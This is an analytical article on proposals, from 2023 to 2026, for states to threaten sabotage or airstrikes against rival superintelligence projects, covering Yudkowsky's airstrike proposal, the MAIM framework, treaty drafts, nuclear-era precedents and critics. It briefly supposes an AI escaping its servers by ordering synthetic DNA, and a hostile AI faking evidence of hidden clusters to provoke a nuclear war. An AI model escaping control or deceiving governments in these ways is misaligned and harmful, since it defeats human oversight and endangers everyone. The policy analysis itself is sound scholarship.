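# Proposals to Declare Rival Superintelligence Projects Intolerable, and Their Reception

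## What it means to declare a rival's AI project intolerable

Since 2023, several AI researchers and policy writers have proposed that governments publicly commit to stopping AI projects that could produce superintelligence, using sabotage or military force if diplomacy and sanctions fail. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some American companies openly aim to build something like this. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how a state could reassure its rivals about its AI plans, cites statements to that effect from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

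The proposals differ a good deal over who would act and how far they would go, but all argue that a superintelligence built by one state would endanger every other state, whether its builder kept control of it or lost it. They conclude that the endangered states should say in advance that they will stop such a project.

### Two ways for a rival to be dangerous

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Schmidt and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that a rival state's race to build a superintelligence puts other states' survival at risk whether or not the rival can control the system. If the rival loses control, the system threatens everyone, including the state that built it. If the rival keeps control, it may gain a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all other states.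 A government therefore does not have to settle how hard AI is to control before it objects to a rival's project.

Some people reach the same conclusion from the risk of losing control alone. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that superintelligence "can have no true owner", which would leave a rival nothing to gain by building it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also argue mainly from loss of control, but they add that a halt would reduce other dangers, so people who do not worry about losing control may support it too.

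*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the dilemma a mathematical form and compares it with the nuclear standoff. Take a state deciding whether to launch a nuclear first strike. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can reply, $D$ the damage if it does not, $I$ the up-front cost of the attempt and $V$ the value of winning. Waiting means survival under the status quo, which the model scores at about zero. Striking is worth $\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$, so it pays only when $V$ exceeds

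$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

With $D = 100$ and $I = 1$, a strike with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 102, and one with a 1% chance only if it is worth more than 10,000. An enemy that can credibly hit back keeps $\pi$ near zero, so waiting stays attractive.

On this model, waiting does not offer the same safety in the AI race. If the leader's AI does what the leader wants, the leader dominates the follower in every domain. If it doesn't, both are ruined. The follower has no equivalent of a second strike, and the proposals in effect substitute sabotage before the project is complete.

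The half of the dilemma about successful control is more contestable. In the model, a leader who succeeds will dominate absolutely. *Demonstrating Restraint* treats this as less certain. It defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A state facing nuclear-armed rivals would have such an advantage only after it had cut the expected harm from their retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require a set of demanding technical conditions to hold. A government confident that its submarines would survive therefore has less reason to treat a rival's well-controlled superintelligence as an emergency. The other half of the dilemma, the danger of losing control, will persuade governments that think such a loss likely, or that agree with Scher and colleagues that even a 10 per cent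 chance of human extinction is too much.

### The vocabulary

A *declared doctrine* is a state's public statement of what it will not tolerate and how it will respond, such as "We will disable any datacenter that trains an AI above this size." The *red line* is the act or threshold meant to trigger the response, here the size of the training run. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, would ban new training runs above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times that many. All the proposals put the red line at some point before a superintelligence appears, because by then it might be too late to stop anything. The line therefore has to apply to chips, training runs or research, and it will catch some projects that would never have become dangerous.

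*Deterrence by denial* discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. For example, a government that expects hackers to ruin its training run may not start one. *Deterrence by punishment* discourages an act by threatening harm beyond its failure, such as sanctions on the government's whole economy. Hendrycks and colleagues rely mostly on denial, because nearly everything on their escalation ladder (a list of responses ordered from mildest to most severe) is aimed at the AI project itself. The top rung also includes punishment, in the form of threats to assets unrelated to AI.

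*Pre-emptive action* is force against an attack that the defender believes is imminent, such as hitting bombers on the runway as they fuel for a raid. *Preventive action* is force against a danger that the defender expects but that is not yet imminent, such as hitting the factory that will build the bombers. The AI proposals use these terms inconsistently. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "preventive sabotage", while the draft treaty says that self-defence may require "pre-emptive actions" because the threat would develop so fast. Both would allow action against a project that has not yet produced anything dangerous, and such action is ordinarily called preventive. Which term applies affects whether the action would be lawful.

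The first reason to announce such a threat is that a secret one deters nobody. Arms-control agreements often leave the possibility of force implicit, but Scher and colleagues spell it out because they regard deterrence as core to the agreement, and because a written provision can also say when force is *not* acceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that a government hit by a cyberattack on its AI project might mistake it for the start of a wider war unless both sides already knew what such attacks were for. The essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that in a well-run state, the violence behind the law is predictable and avoidable by design. Declaring a doctrine would be an attempt to make force between states predictable and avoidable too.

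A government must also decide how much of its policy to announce. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, distinguishes a detailed and largely classified policy for a government's own officials from a "public declaratory posture", which it says should be concise and deliberately less specific. A vague posture leaves the government more options, but a rival will also find it harder to know what to avoid.

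### Forecast, advice and declaration

Discussions of the subject often conflate a forecast that states *will* sabotage rivals' AI projects, advice that they *should*, and a declaration by a government that it *will*. Evidence that datacenters are easy to sabotage supports the forecast. It does little to support the advice, which depends on what would happen afterwards, and it cannot turn the forecast or the advice into a government's commitment.

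*Superintelligence Strategy* forecasts that rivals will meet any bid for AI dominance with sabotage, a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and colleagues call this "the default regime" and say that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. They also recommend measures to maintain it, including clearer escalation ladders, better means of cyberattack and datacenters built far from cities. It may seem odd for a default to need so much maintenance, but they compare it to the Cold War, when mutual vulnerability arose as a by-product of nuclear stockpiles and the superpowers still had to protect it, notably with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. That is a fair reply, but it weakens the forecast, because a regime that needs deliberate care might not last without it.

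Barnett and Scher (2025) also take the forecast seriously, but they withhold the advice. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they treat "Threat of Sabotage" as one of four scenarios for the world's response to advanced AI. They rate its risk of war as high, its risk of losing control of AI as moderate, and its stability as ambiguous. One difficulty is that security at the leading AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, yet weak enough for foreign governments to observe the projects and interfere with them. Barnett and Scher prefer an internationally agreed halt, and their research questions include how states might move from sabotage to an agreement.

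A declaration has to come from a government, and none of these documents does. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still listed the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy as a significant gap in American policy. Even that strategy would be meant to protect American AI projects from theft and sabotage, which is a different and much smaller commitment than a doctrine of stopping other countries' projects.

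### Precedents

Hendrycks and colleagues briefly cite two precedents from the nuclear age, and both are less clear-cut than they suggest. In the first, they say, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Between the end of the Second World War and the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, Russell wanted the West to use its atomic monopoly to press Moscow into accepting a world government, or at least international control of atomic energy. Scholars disagree about whether this amounted to advocating preventive war.

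Perkins (1994) separates two positions. The unconditional position is that the West ought to make war on the Soviet Union now or in the near future. The conditional position is that it ought to do so if the Soviets refuse its terms, in the hope that the threat alone will make them accept. Perkins places Russell in the conditional camp. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, argues that Russell called for preventive war, but admits that this account draws fewer moral distinctions. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, like Perkins, reads Russell as making a conditional threat in order to prevent war, and notes that Russell changed policy once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs.

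The conditional reading seems better, but it does not make Russell's position mild. Blitz quotes Russell as writing that if the Soviet Union had not given way after time for mature consideration, war would be justified, and that "a *casus belli* would not be difficult to find." Anyone who makes a conditional threat in earnest has to be ready for the condition to be met. Albert Einstein, who shared Russell's aim of a world government, wanted to invite the Soviet Union to join and, if it refused, to set up the organization without it and let it join later. The AI proposals are conditional threats like Russell's, in which a rival is told to stop its project or have it stopped.

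The other precedent is American planning against China's nuclear programme. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) documents this planning from declassified papers. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff completed a study of how to "persuade or compel" China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. Its options ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons facilities. The Chiefs thought joint action with the Soviet Union was the best course and conceded that force came with "no guarantee" of success. Officials also discussed covert operations, including raids by Taiwanese commandos, according to the National Security Archive (2001).

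Moscow would not help the United States stop China's nuclear programme. The Soviet ambassador showed no interest when the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised China with him in May 1963, and Nikita Khrushchev gave no answer when an American envoy sounded him out, according to the Los Angeles Times report *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. Robert Johnson, a State Department analyst, argued that a strike might miss part of the programme, that China could rebuild and that the political costs would last. He also thought that a nuclear-armed China might behave less recklessly than many officials feared. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers opposed unprovoked military action by the United States alone, and China tested its first bomb the following month.

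In public, Washington played down the programme rather than declaring it intolerable. From 1962 it ran an information campaign, partly covert, to soften the effect of a Chinese test on Asian opinion, and weeks before the explosion a State Department spokesman said that the United States had "fully anticipated the possibility". The papers also show that Washington understood the programme poorly. Air Force intelligence had thought a test might come in late 1961, and analysts who expected a plutonium bomb learned afterwards that China had used uranium. The episode is evidence that a great power will seriously consider crippling a rival's weapons programme, and that it may decide against doing so after looking closely at the option.

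A precursor within AI policy itself came from the researcher Haydn Belfield, who asked what a government should do on learning, with more than 75 per cent probability, that a rival would be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. Belfield saw three possible responses:

1. Acquiescence, which avoids a conflict but leaves the rival to deploy on its own terms. Great powers seldom accept such a threat, though there are exceptions: the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the years when only one of them had the atomic bomb.
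2. An agreement before deployment, covering both the safety of the system and the uses its owner may put it to. Here the obstacle is commitment, because each side needs assurance that the other is keeping its word.
3. The threat of coercion, beginning with sanctions and moving through clandestine operations to military strikes. A state can do this without anyone's consent, but each step may only delay a determined rival, and its failure creates pressure to take the next.

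Belfield judged an agreement the least bad of the three, but was not sure states could solve the commitment problem. The responses can also work together, since very careful threats might bring a rival back to negotiations, much as deterrence and arms control arguably supported each other during the Cold War.

### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

The July 2026 entry is the odd one out, since it would protect a state's own AI projects.

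- **March 2023**, Yudkowsky. Trigger: a country outside an international moratorium builds a large cluster of AI chips. Actor: the states that have joined the moratorium. Most severe response: an airstrike on the datacenter, even at some risk of nuclear war.
- **March 2025**, Hendrycks and colleagues. Trigger: a project that rivals see as a bid for dominance or as likely to escape control. Actor: any rival state. Most severe response: physical attacks on datacenters and, at the extreme, broader hostilities.
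- **November 2025**, Scher and colleagues. Trigger: credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence in violation of its terms, or is about to. Actor: any state that has joined. Most severe response: military action to destroy AI hardware.
- **July 2026**, *AI Security Priorities*. Trigger: theft of American AI models or attacks on American AI infrastructure. Actor: the United States. Most severe response named: economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences.

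## The 2023 call to strike rogue datacenters

Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He published his own proposal in TIME on 29 March, and people have argued ever since about one sentence in it on destroying datacenters by airstrike.

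### From the premise to the airstrike

Yudkowsky's premise is that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like present methods, by far the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He argues that its developers would not know how to make it care about people, and that an AI that did not care would use people's atoms for something else, even if it did not hate them. He also expects it to get beyond its servers. For example, it could email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and build its own biological machinery from there.

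Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it, so the first attempt would have to succeed. AI research had taken more than sixty years to reach GPT-4, and Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could well take another thirty. A six-month pause would make little difference. He asked for this instead:

1. Stop all large training runs and shut down the large clusters of AI chips, worldwide and indefinitely. Governments and militaries get no exemption. Yudkowsky considered one for AI trained purely on problems in biology, but would drop it if it complicated matters at all.
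2. Cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the cap over the years. Better algorithms can produce the same system with fewer chips, so a fixed cap would let through more and more dangerous systems.
3. Make agreements with other countries immediately, so that the work does not simply move abroad. If the United States goes first, China has to be able to see that it is not seeking an advantage.
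4. Track every AI chip sold.
5. If a country outside the agreement builds a cluster anyway, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

On Yudkowsky's premise, the ban would achieve little without the last item, because a datacenter in a country that never joined would be as deadly to the members as one of their own. He also wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies would run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

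### Why he would risk a nuclear war

A nuclear war would kill an enormous number of people but would probably leave survivors. If the alternative is that nobody survives, it makes sense to accept some chance of the war. How much chance depends on a few quantities that Yudkowsky did not estimate. Suppose that a strike lowers the probability of human extinction by $r$ and raises the probability of nuclear war by $q$, and that the war would kill a fraction $f$ of humanity. Counting only people alive today, the strike saves more lives than it costs, on average, when

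$$r > qf$$

If a strike has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that would kill half of humanity, $qf$ is 5 percentage points. Someone who thinks the training run would almost certainly kill everyone, and that the strike has an even chance of preventing this for good, puts $r$ near 50 points. The strike then prevents about ten times as many expected deaths as it causes. Someone else might think the run has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that the strike would remove only a fifth of that danger because the country would rebuild in a better-protected place. That makes $r$ one point, and the strike causes five times as many expected deaths as it prevents. Counting future generations, who would never live if humanity died out, makes the strike look better in both cases.

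A critic therefore needs more than some doubt about extinction. Even a 10 per cent chance of it would give 10 points against 5 if a strike reliably removed the danger. The simplest objection is that the danger is negligible. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* made this objection, calling AI systems "stochastic parrots" with no mind to speak of and contrasting an imagined threat with nuclear weapons, which exist. That description of AI has become much less plausible. By April 2026, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky could point to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had shown that it could find critical security flaws in every operating system and browser. But a critic can accept that AI is this capable and still reject his premise, because a capable AI is not necessarily uncontrollable.

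Another response is to deny that the threat would work. *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that the proposal may make sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, thinks extinction nearly certain, but argues that it makes no sense for the many readers who think extinction much less likely. (The forum is a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk.) The post imagines Xi Jinping threatening to bomb Silicon Valley's datacenters unless the United States dismantles OpenAI and bans AI research within six months. It puts the chance that Washington would comply at under 1 per cent, because Washington would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite more ultimatums from China and everyone else. More likely, the United States would speed up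 its AI research, with less care for safety, and hide its datacenters. When the deadline passed, China would have to back down or start a war.

A treaty changes this less than one might hope, the author argues, because a nuclear-armed country that refuses to join is in the same position as the United States in the example. Three more objections follow:

- A world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have better options. It could spend trillions on safety research, or cut off the offending country's supply of chips.
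- It would be wrong to bomb a small country for breaking a treaty it never signed. The author's example is Uganda, training an AI to look for a cure for a disease.
- A hostile AI could turn the policy to its own ends by faking evidence of hidden clusters in Russia and letting the nuclear powers fight.

Xi's ultimatum differs somewhat from Yudkowsky's proposal. In the example, a lone rival makes a demand that would plainly benefit it, whereas Yudkowsky's coalition would already have stopped its own large training runs. He also allows for sanctions and diplomacy before any attack, so the disagreement about milder measures is about what to do once they have failed. But the objection about nuclear-armed holdouts still applies. His answer is that the coalition must make its intentions unmistakable. He wrote on 31 March 2023 that the worst case would be for Russia to believe that a threat of nuclear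 retaliation would make the allies back down when they would actually strike anyway. Clarity reduces that danger, but it does nothing about a government that understands the threat and refuses on principle to yield, which is the case the forum post describes.

### What he meant about nuclear weapons

Many readers took the article as a proposal to use nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied in notes on Twitter, now appended to a copy of the TIME article. He wrote that he had meant a conventional strike, and that the risk of nuclear exchange was that the other country would retaliate. He thought the allies should be willing to run that risk even if the country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them, but he saw no reason to give up the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. In 2026 he called the taboo one of the great triumphs since the Second World War, said that a conventional missile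 would do "quite well" against a datacenter, and said that the magazine had given him one day to write the piece.

The notes settle the question of weapons, and the article's wording supports Yudkowsky: he had asked for a willingness to risk a nuclear exchange, not for a nuclear attack. The notes do not change the article's ranking of dangers, which put preventing AI extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange. A state that adopted this ranking would be saying that it would accept nuclear war if it had to choose between the two. In one respect the notes go further than the article, which mentioned "some risk" of nuclear exchange. In the notes, Yudkowsky wrote that countries that believed in the danger would not let Russia finish a large cluster even if they knew for certain that Russia would respond to its destruction with nuclear weapons.

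Press coverage was partly right. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, reported that Yudkowsky thought "we should be prepared to blow up rogue data centers" and quoted the airstrike sentence in full, without suggesting that he wanted nuclear strikes. VICE's headline, that he thought nuclear war preferable to advanced AI, is a blunt but fair summary of how he ranked the two. The article itself wrongly reported that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke" countries that would not stop their research.

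VICE was more convincing about how a great power would react. Its writer saw the United States and China as the obvious parties and thought that an airstrike by either on the other would start a war, "full stop". The Pentagon had recently shot down a Chinese balloon over American territory, and the writer could not imagine a mild response to the bombing of a datacenter in San Antonio. In the inequality above, this puts $q$ close to 1 when the target is a superpower. Yudkowsky's argument can still hold in that case, but only for someone nearly as sure as he is that the datacenter would otherwise kill everyone.

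### The White House and Niall Ferguson

The article came up at the White House daily briefing on 30 March, the day after it was published. A reporter told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believed that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die," and asked whether she would agree that this did not sound good. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies the reporter as Peter Doocy.

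Jean-Pierre laughed and complimented Doocy on his delivery, according to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). She then said that there was "a comprehensive process in place" and pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had issued the previous October. When Doocy asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she gave much the same answer. Doocy had not mentioned the airstrikes, so her answers are not evidence of what the administration thought of them.

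The historian Niall Ferguson took the warning more seriously. In a Bloomberg column that the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld reprinted on 9 April as *The aliens have landed, and we created them*, he described Yudkowsky as "not some random Cassandra" and observed that most of AI's defenders had money in it. But he thought a complete freeze was about as likely to succeed as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear research under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and an arms race followed. Ferguson thought AI would be even harder to stop because companies do most of the research. Private investors put $92 billion into AI in 2022, and companies produced 32 significant models, compared with three from universities.

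In his notes of 31 March, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt the proposal either, and that he expected everyone to die. He also agreed that a plan requiring every country's consent would be hopeless. The willingness to strike was meant to avoid that requirement, so the coalition would not need Russia to join as long as it could stop Russia from building. American officials had considered something similar against China's nuclear programme in the 1960s and decided against it, a discouraging precedent for a plan that depends on great powers being willing to strike.

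By 2026 Yudkowsky was relying more on the nuclear comparison. He wrote that some people in the 1940s and 1950s wrongly thought only a world dictatorship could keep every country from acquiring the bomb. Ferguson's column supports this point, since it credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states. But the treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their arsenals, while Yudkowsky is asking the leading AI powers to stop as well. In that respect his plan is closer to the Baruch Plan, which failed.

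### The charge that he incited violence

Other critics said that the article was a call for violence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the charge on Twitter in 2023, as the podcast host Liron Shapira recalled in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, a debate from April 2026. Yudkowsky answered on 30 March 2023 that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force. He said that people who defy a law go to jail, and that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He cited George Orwell's complaint that governments use euphemism to win support for brutal policies by hiding the harm they do. He said he had stated the harm his own proposal could do partly so that honest opponents could argue that it was too great.

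The charge returned in April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, while his family was inside. Shapira, who shares Yudkowsky's fears, invited the AI engineer John Alioto to argue against the article. Alioto did not hold Yudkowsky responsible for the attack, but thought that violent rhetoric made such acts seem acceptable and discredited whoever used it. He also pointed out that people work in datacenters, and that the proposal made no exception for allies or for a datacenter underneath the Kremlin. Shapira replied that a strictly enforced treaty could play out in many ways, most of them peaceful, and that it was misleading to describe the whole plan by the one case in which somebody breaks the ban and ignores every warning.

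Yudkowsky responded in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that private violence could not achieve anything. If somebody ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips it had planned to buy. If an executive changed their mind and tried to shut a laboratory down, the owners would find a replacement. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. Only a worldwide ban could help, and only states could impose one. He also complained that opponents had invented quotations in which he called for "bombing" or "nuking" datacenters.

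Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on incitement. He had written about what governments should do to a foreign datacenter that breaches an international ban, and his premise gives a private attacker no reason to act. Alioto's separate complaint that the proposal makes no exceptions is still valid. The word "lawful" is also a problem, because Yudkowsky distinguishes lawful force from violence, but the datacenter he would strike belongs to a country that never accepted the law in question. He conceded that such a strike would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. A reader commenting on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* objected that the Osirak raid was itself unlawful and that no treaty had authorized it, though the reader thought Israel had been right to carry it out.

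### The book of 2025 and the restatement of 2026

Yudkowsky made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of his institute. They still called for airstrikes, but were more exact about what would be illegal. In 2023 Yudkowsky had written only of "large" clusters. He and Soares proposed that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without the kind of international monitoring that governments apply to nuclear material. A single AI server holds about eight chips. They wrote that countries should be ready to bomb unregistered datacenters even at the risk of nuclear war, "because datacenters can kill more people than nuclear weapons."

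A threshold this low leaves a wide margin in case algorithms improve, the problem that the falling cap of 2023 was meant to solve. It also subjects many university departments and small companies to inspection, and a government would struggle to persuade anyone that a dozen unregistered chips justified an act of war. The draft treaty that researchers at the institute published two months after the book covers such cases in far more detail.

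A reviewer for Lawfare, which covers law and national security, called the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions. That is a fair objection to Yudkowsky's near-certainty but a weaker one to the policy, which someone could support even if they thought extinction was much less likely, provided that the threat usually worked without a war. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would count the book a success if it helped to bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down, and that anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize".

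Yudkowsky's 2026 essay replaces the demand to shut down every large cluster with a plan to gather the chips into a limited number of datacenters and allow their use only under international supervision, which could let existing AI systems keep running. He also sounds less resigned. When the backers of a proposed national ban on new datacenters asked for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a datacenter abroad. They later added a provision against exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules, which puts pressure on other countries without threatening to bomb them. Yudkowsky was amazed that his words might have had an effect.

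The essay also gives his clearest account of how a confrontation would go. In his example, North Korea, with about fifty nuclear bombs, steals enough chips to build an unmonitored datacenter. He says diplomats should tell North Korea that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that the datacenter will be destroyed with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. If North Korea refuses, the strike goes ahead. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would then use its bombs, because the consequences for the country would be dire, but he would accept the risk.

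Yudkowsky has chosen the case that suits him best, in which the two strongest powers agree and the country that defies them is weak and had to steal its chips. In his 2023 notes, the holdout was Russia, which has thousands of nuclear warheads, and the coalition included China. He has not said what the others should do if the country that refuses to stop is China or the United States, where most of the world's advanced AI is built.

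## The 2025 framework of mutual sabotage

Yudkowsky wanted a coalition of states to enforce a ban. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expected rival states to stop one another without a ban, each acting for its own survival. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return.

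*Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence with nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced AI chips and models away from terrorists, and competitiveness, which includes making more chips in the United States to reduce the country's dependence on Taiwan. Nonproliferation supports deterrence because a rival can threaten a government's datacenters, but a terrorist group with a stolen model may have nothing comparable to threaten.

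### Three strategies the authors reject

Supporters of a hands-off strategy want no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. They oppose mandatory testing and export controls because they think rules would slow American companies and let China win. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that unrestricted chips and models would reach hostile states and terrorists, who could use them to design pathogens or attack power grids. They consider the strategy neither credible nor coherent as national security policy.

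*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a voluntary moratorium would not hold. Supporters of a moratorium expect the major powers to stop once tests show that AI has become dangerous, for example by becoming very good at hacking, but armed forces want exactly these abilities. Without inspections, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would carry on, and without a threat of force, some state would eventually break the agreement. Yudkowsky also thought that a ban needed force behind it, but *Superintelligence Strategy* would allow more than he would, letting AI development continue as long as nobody makes a bid for dominance.

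The monopoly strategy is to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate everyone else. Its best-known version is a "Manhattan Project" for AI, which a commission advising the US Congress recommended in 2024. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would sabotage such a project long before it finished. Its datacenters would be easy to find. Many leading researchers at American laboratories have family or backgrounds in rival countries, and many others would fail to get a security clearance. Protecting the project from a superpower would take time and money that it would need to stay ahead.

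This argument against a monopoly depends on the forecast that rivals will intervene. If China did not intervene, an American government confident of controlling its AI would have much less reason to avoid the race. The risk of losing control would remain, but people who favour a monopoly tend to think they can manage it.

### How the threat should work

The process begins when a state tries to turn a lead in AI into a strategic monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this would probably require overcoming nuclear deterrence, which is difficult, but they think a superintelligence might manage it by inventing new weapons. Possible examples include much better missile defences and cyberweapons that could cripple a whole country. Other states cannot rely on a promise that the leader will use its AI peacefully, so once they detect the project, they start to climb an escalation ladder:

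1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what the project is doing and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the work, and the victim may not realize that anyone has attacked it.
3. Overt cyberattack. The attacker disrupts the project in a way that the victim can plainly see.
4. Kinetic attack. The attacker destroys datacenters by physical force. The authors think this is probably unnecessary, but expect some leaders to consider it if everything milder has failed.
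5. Broader hostilities. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, or moves on to an ordinary military confrontation.

Suppose Washington starts a programme to automate AI research completely. Chinese intelligence learns of it, and Chinese diplomats say that Beijing will not accept it. A few months later, training runs begin to fail for no obvious reason. Washington can stop, agree to inspections, or spend heavily on protection, knowing that worse attacks may follow. If it had expected all this, it might never have begun. That expectation is the deterrent, and the authors hope that it would usually make the attacks unnecessary.

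The arrangement favours the saboteur in one respect, because a project must withstand every capable rival to avoid being disabled. Today's projects are also poorly protected. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

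### Intelligence recursion as the trigger

*Superintelligence Strategy* singles out *intelligence recursion* as especially worth deterring. The term means fully autonomous AI research, in which AIs design their successors, and it goes beyond the current practice of human researchers using AI to help them.

To illustrate it, they imagine one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. Its owner makes 10,000 copies, which together do as much work as a million human researchers. Progress would speed up by much less than that, partly because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. But even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

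A recursion like this could very quickly turn a small lead into a large one, upsetting the balance between states. Delaney and another AI policy researcher, Peter Wildeford, have objected that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, too close for either to dominate. But if the leader were six months ahead when it started a tenfold recursion, and its rival continued at the old pace, then after a year the leader would have made ten years of progress and the rival one. The gap would have grown from six months to nine and a half years.

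The same process could also cause the leader to lose control, since AIs would design their successors with very little human oversight. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think that even a state's allies would be gravely concerned if it began such a recursion. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce a superintelligence, long enough for rivals to interfere, although one critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take only days or weeks. There is also a dispute over whether "fully autonomous" is precise enough to serve as a red line, because the human share of the work may shrink gradually.

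AI companies are open about their interest in this kind of research. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that AI systems that help to make smarter ones could turn a temporary lead into a durable advantage. In March 2026, Schmidt said that recursive self-improvement was "not happening yet", according to a transcript in The Singju Post (2026). He said that many people he knows in San Francisco believe it will arrive within two to three years. He gave the example of a company that goes from a thousand human researchers to perhaps a million AI ones, limited only by its electricity supply.

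Hendrycks and colleagues do not want to rule out a recursion forever. If humanity decides to attempt one, they want it to happen "in a controlled environment with extensive preparation and oversight", without the pressure of a race. The standoff is a way to gain time for that preparation, but it provides no way to determine when the preparation is good enough or which states would have to agree.

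### Measures to keep the standoff stable

The authors recommend several precautions, because a standoff based on sabotage could easily get out of hand.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states first clarify the escalation ladder, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. Each state has to know that the others are ready to disable a dangerous project, and that everyone else knows it too. The paper also recommends that states develop better cyberattacks, so that they have less need for missiles.

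The framework calls for building new AI datacenters in remote places, so that an attack on one would kill as few people as possible. The superpowers put many missile silos far from large cities during the Cold War for the same reason. Fewer deaths would also put less pressure on the attacked country to retaliate. The drawback is that a government may be more willing to order an attack that is unlikely to kill anyone, including an attack based on a mistake.

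Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments should avoid hardening their AI projects heavily against other great powers, because a rival that can no longer disable a project quietly may turn to missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, like Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models. Security specialists grade protection from SL1 to SL5, where the top level should withstand the most capable states. Hendrycks and colleagues would concentrate on SL3 or SL4, which should be enough to stop terrorists and dishonest employees.

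This is probably the hardest measure to persuade governments to adopt. If China can sabotage a laboratory, it can also steal from it, and a stolen model could help China make its own bid. A government that followed the advice would give up part of its lead in return for stability, and would have to trust that its rivals were equally vulnerable.

Inspections would reduce the need for spying. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand access to one another's datacenters, but human inspectors might leave with trade secrets. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests AI inspectors, which would examine the code on site and report only whether the project was keeping to its declared limits. Nobody has yet shown that rival governments would trust such a system, and each would want to know who had built it.

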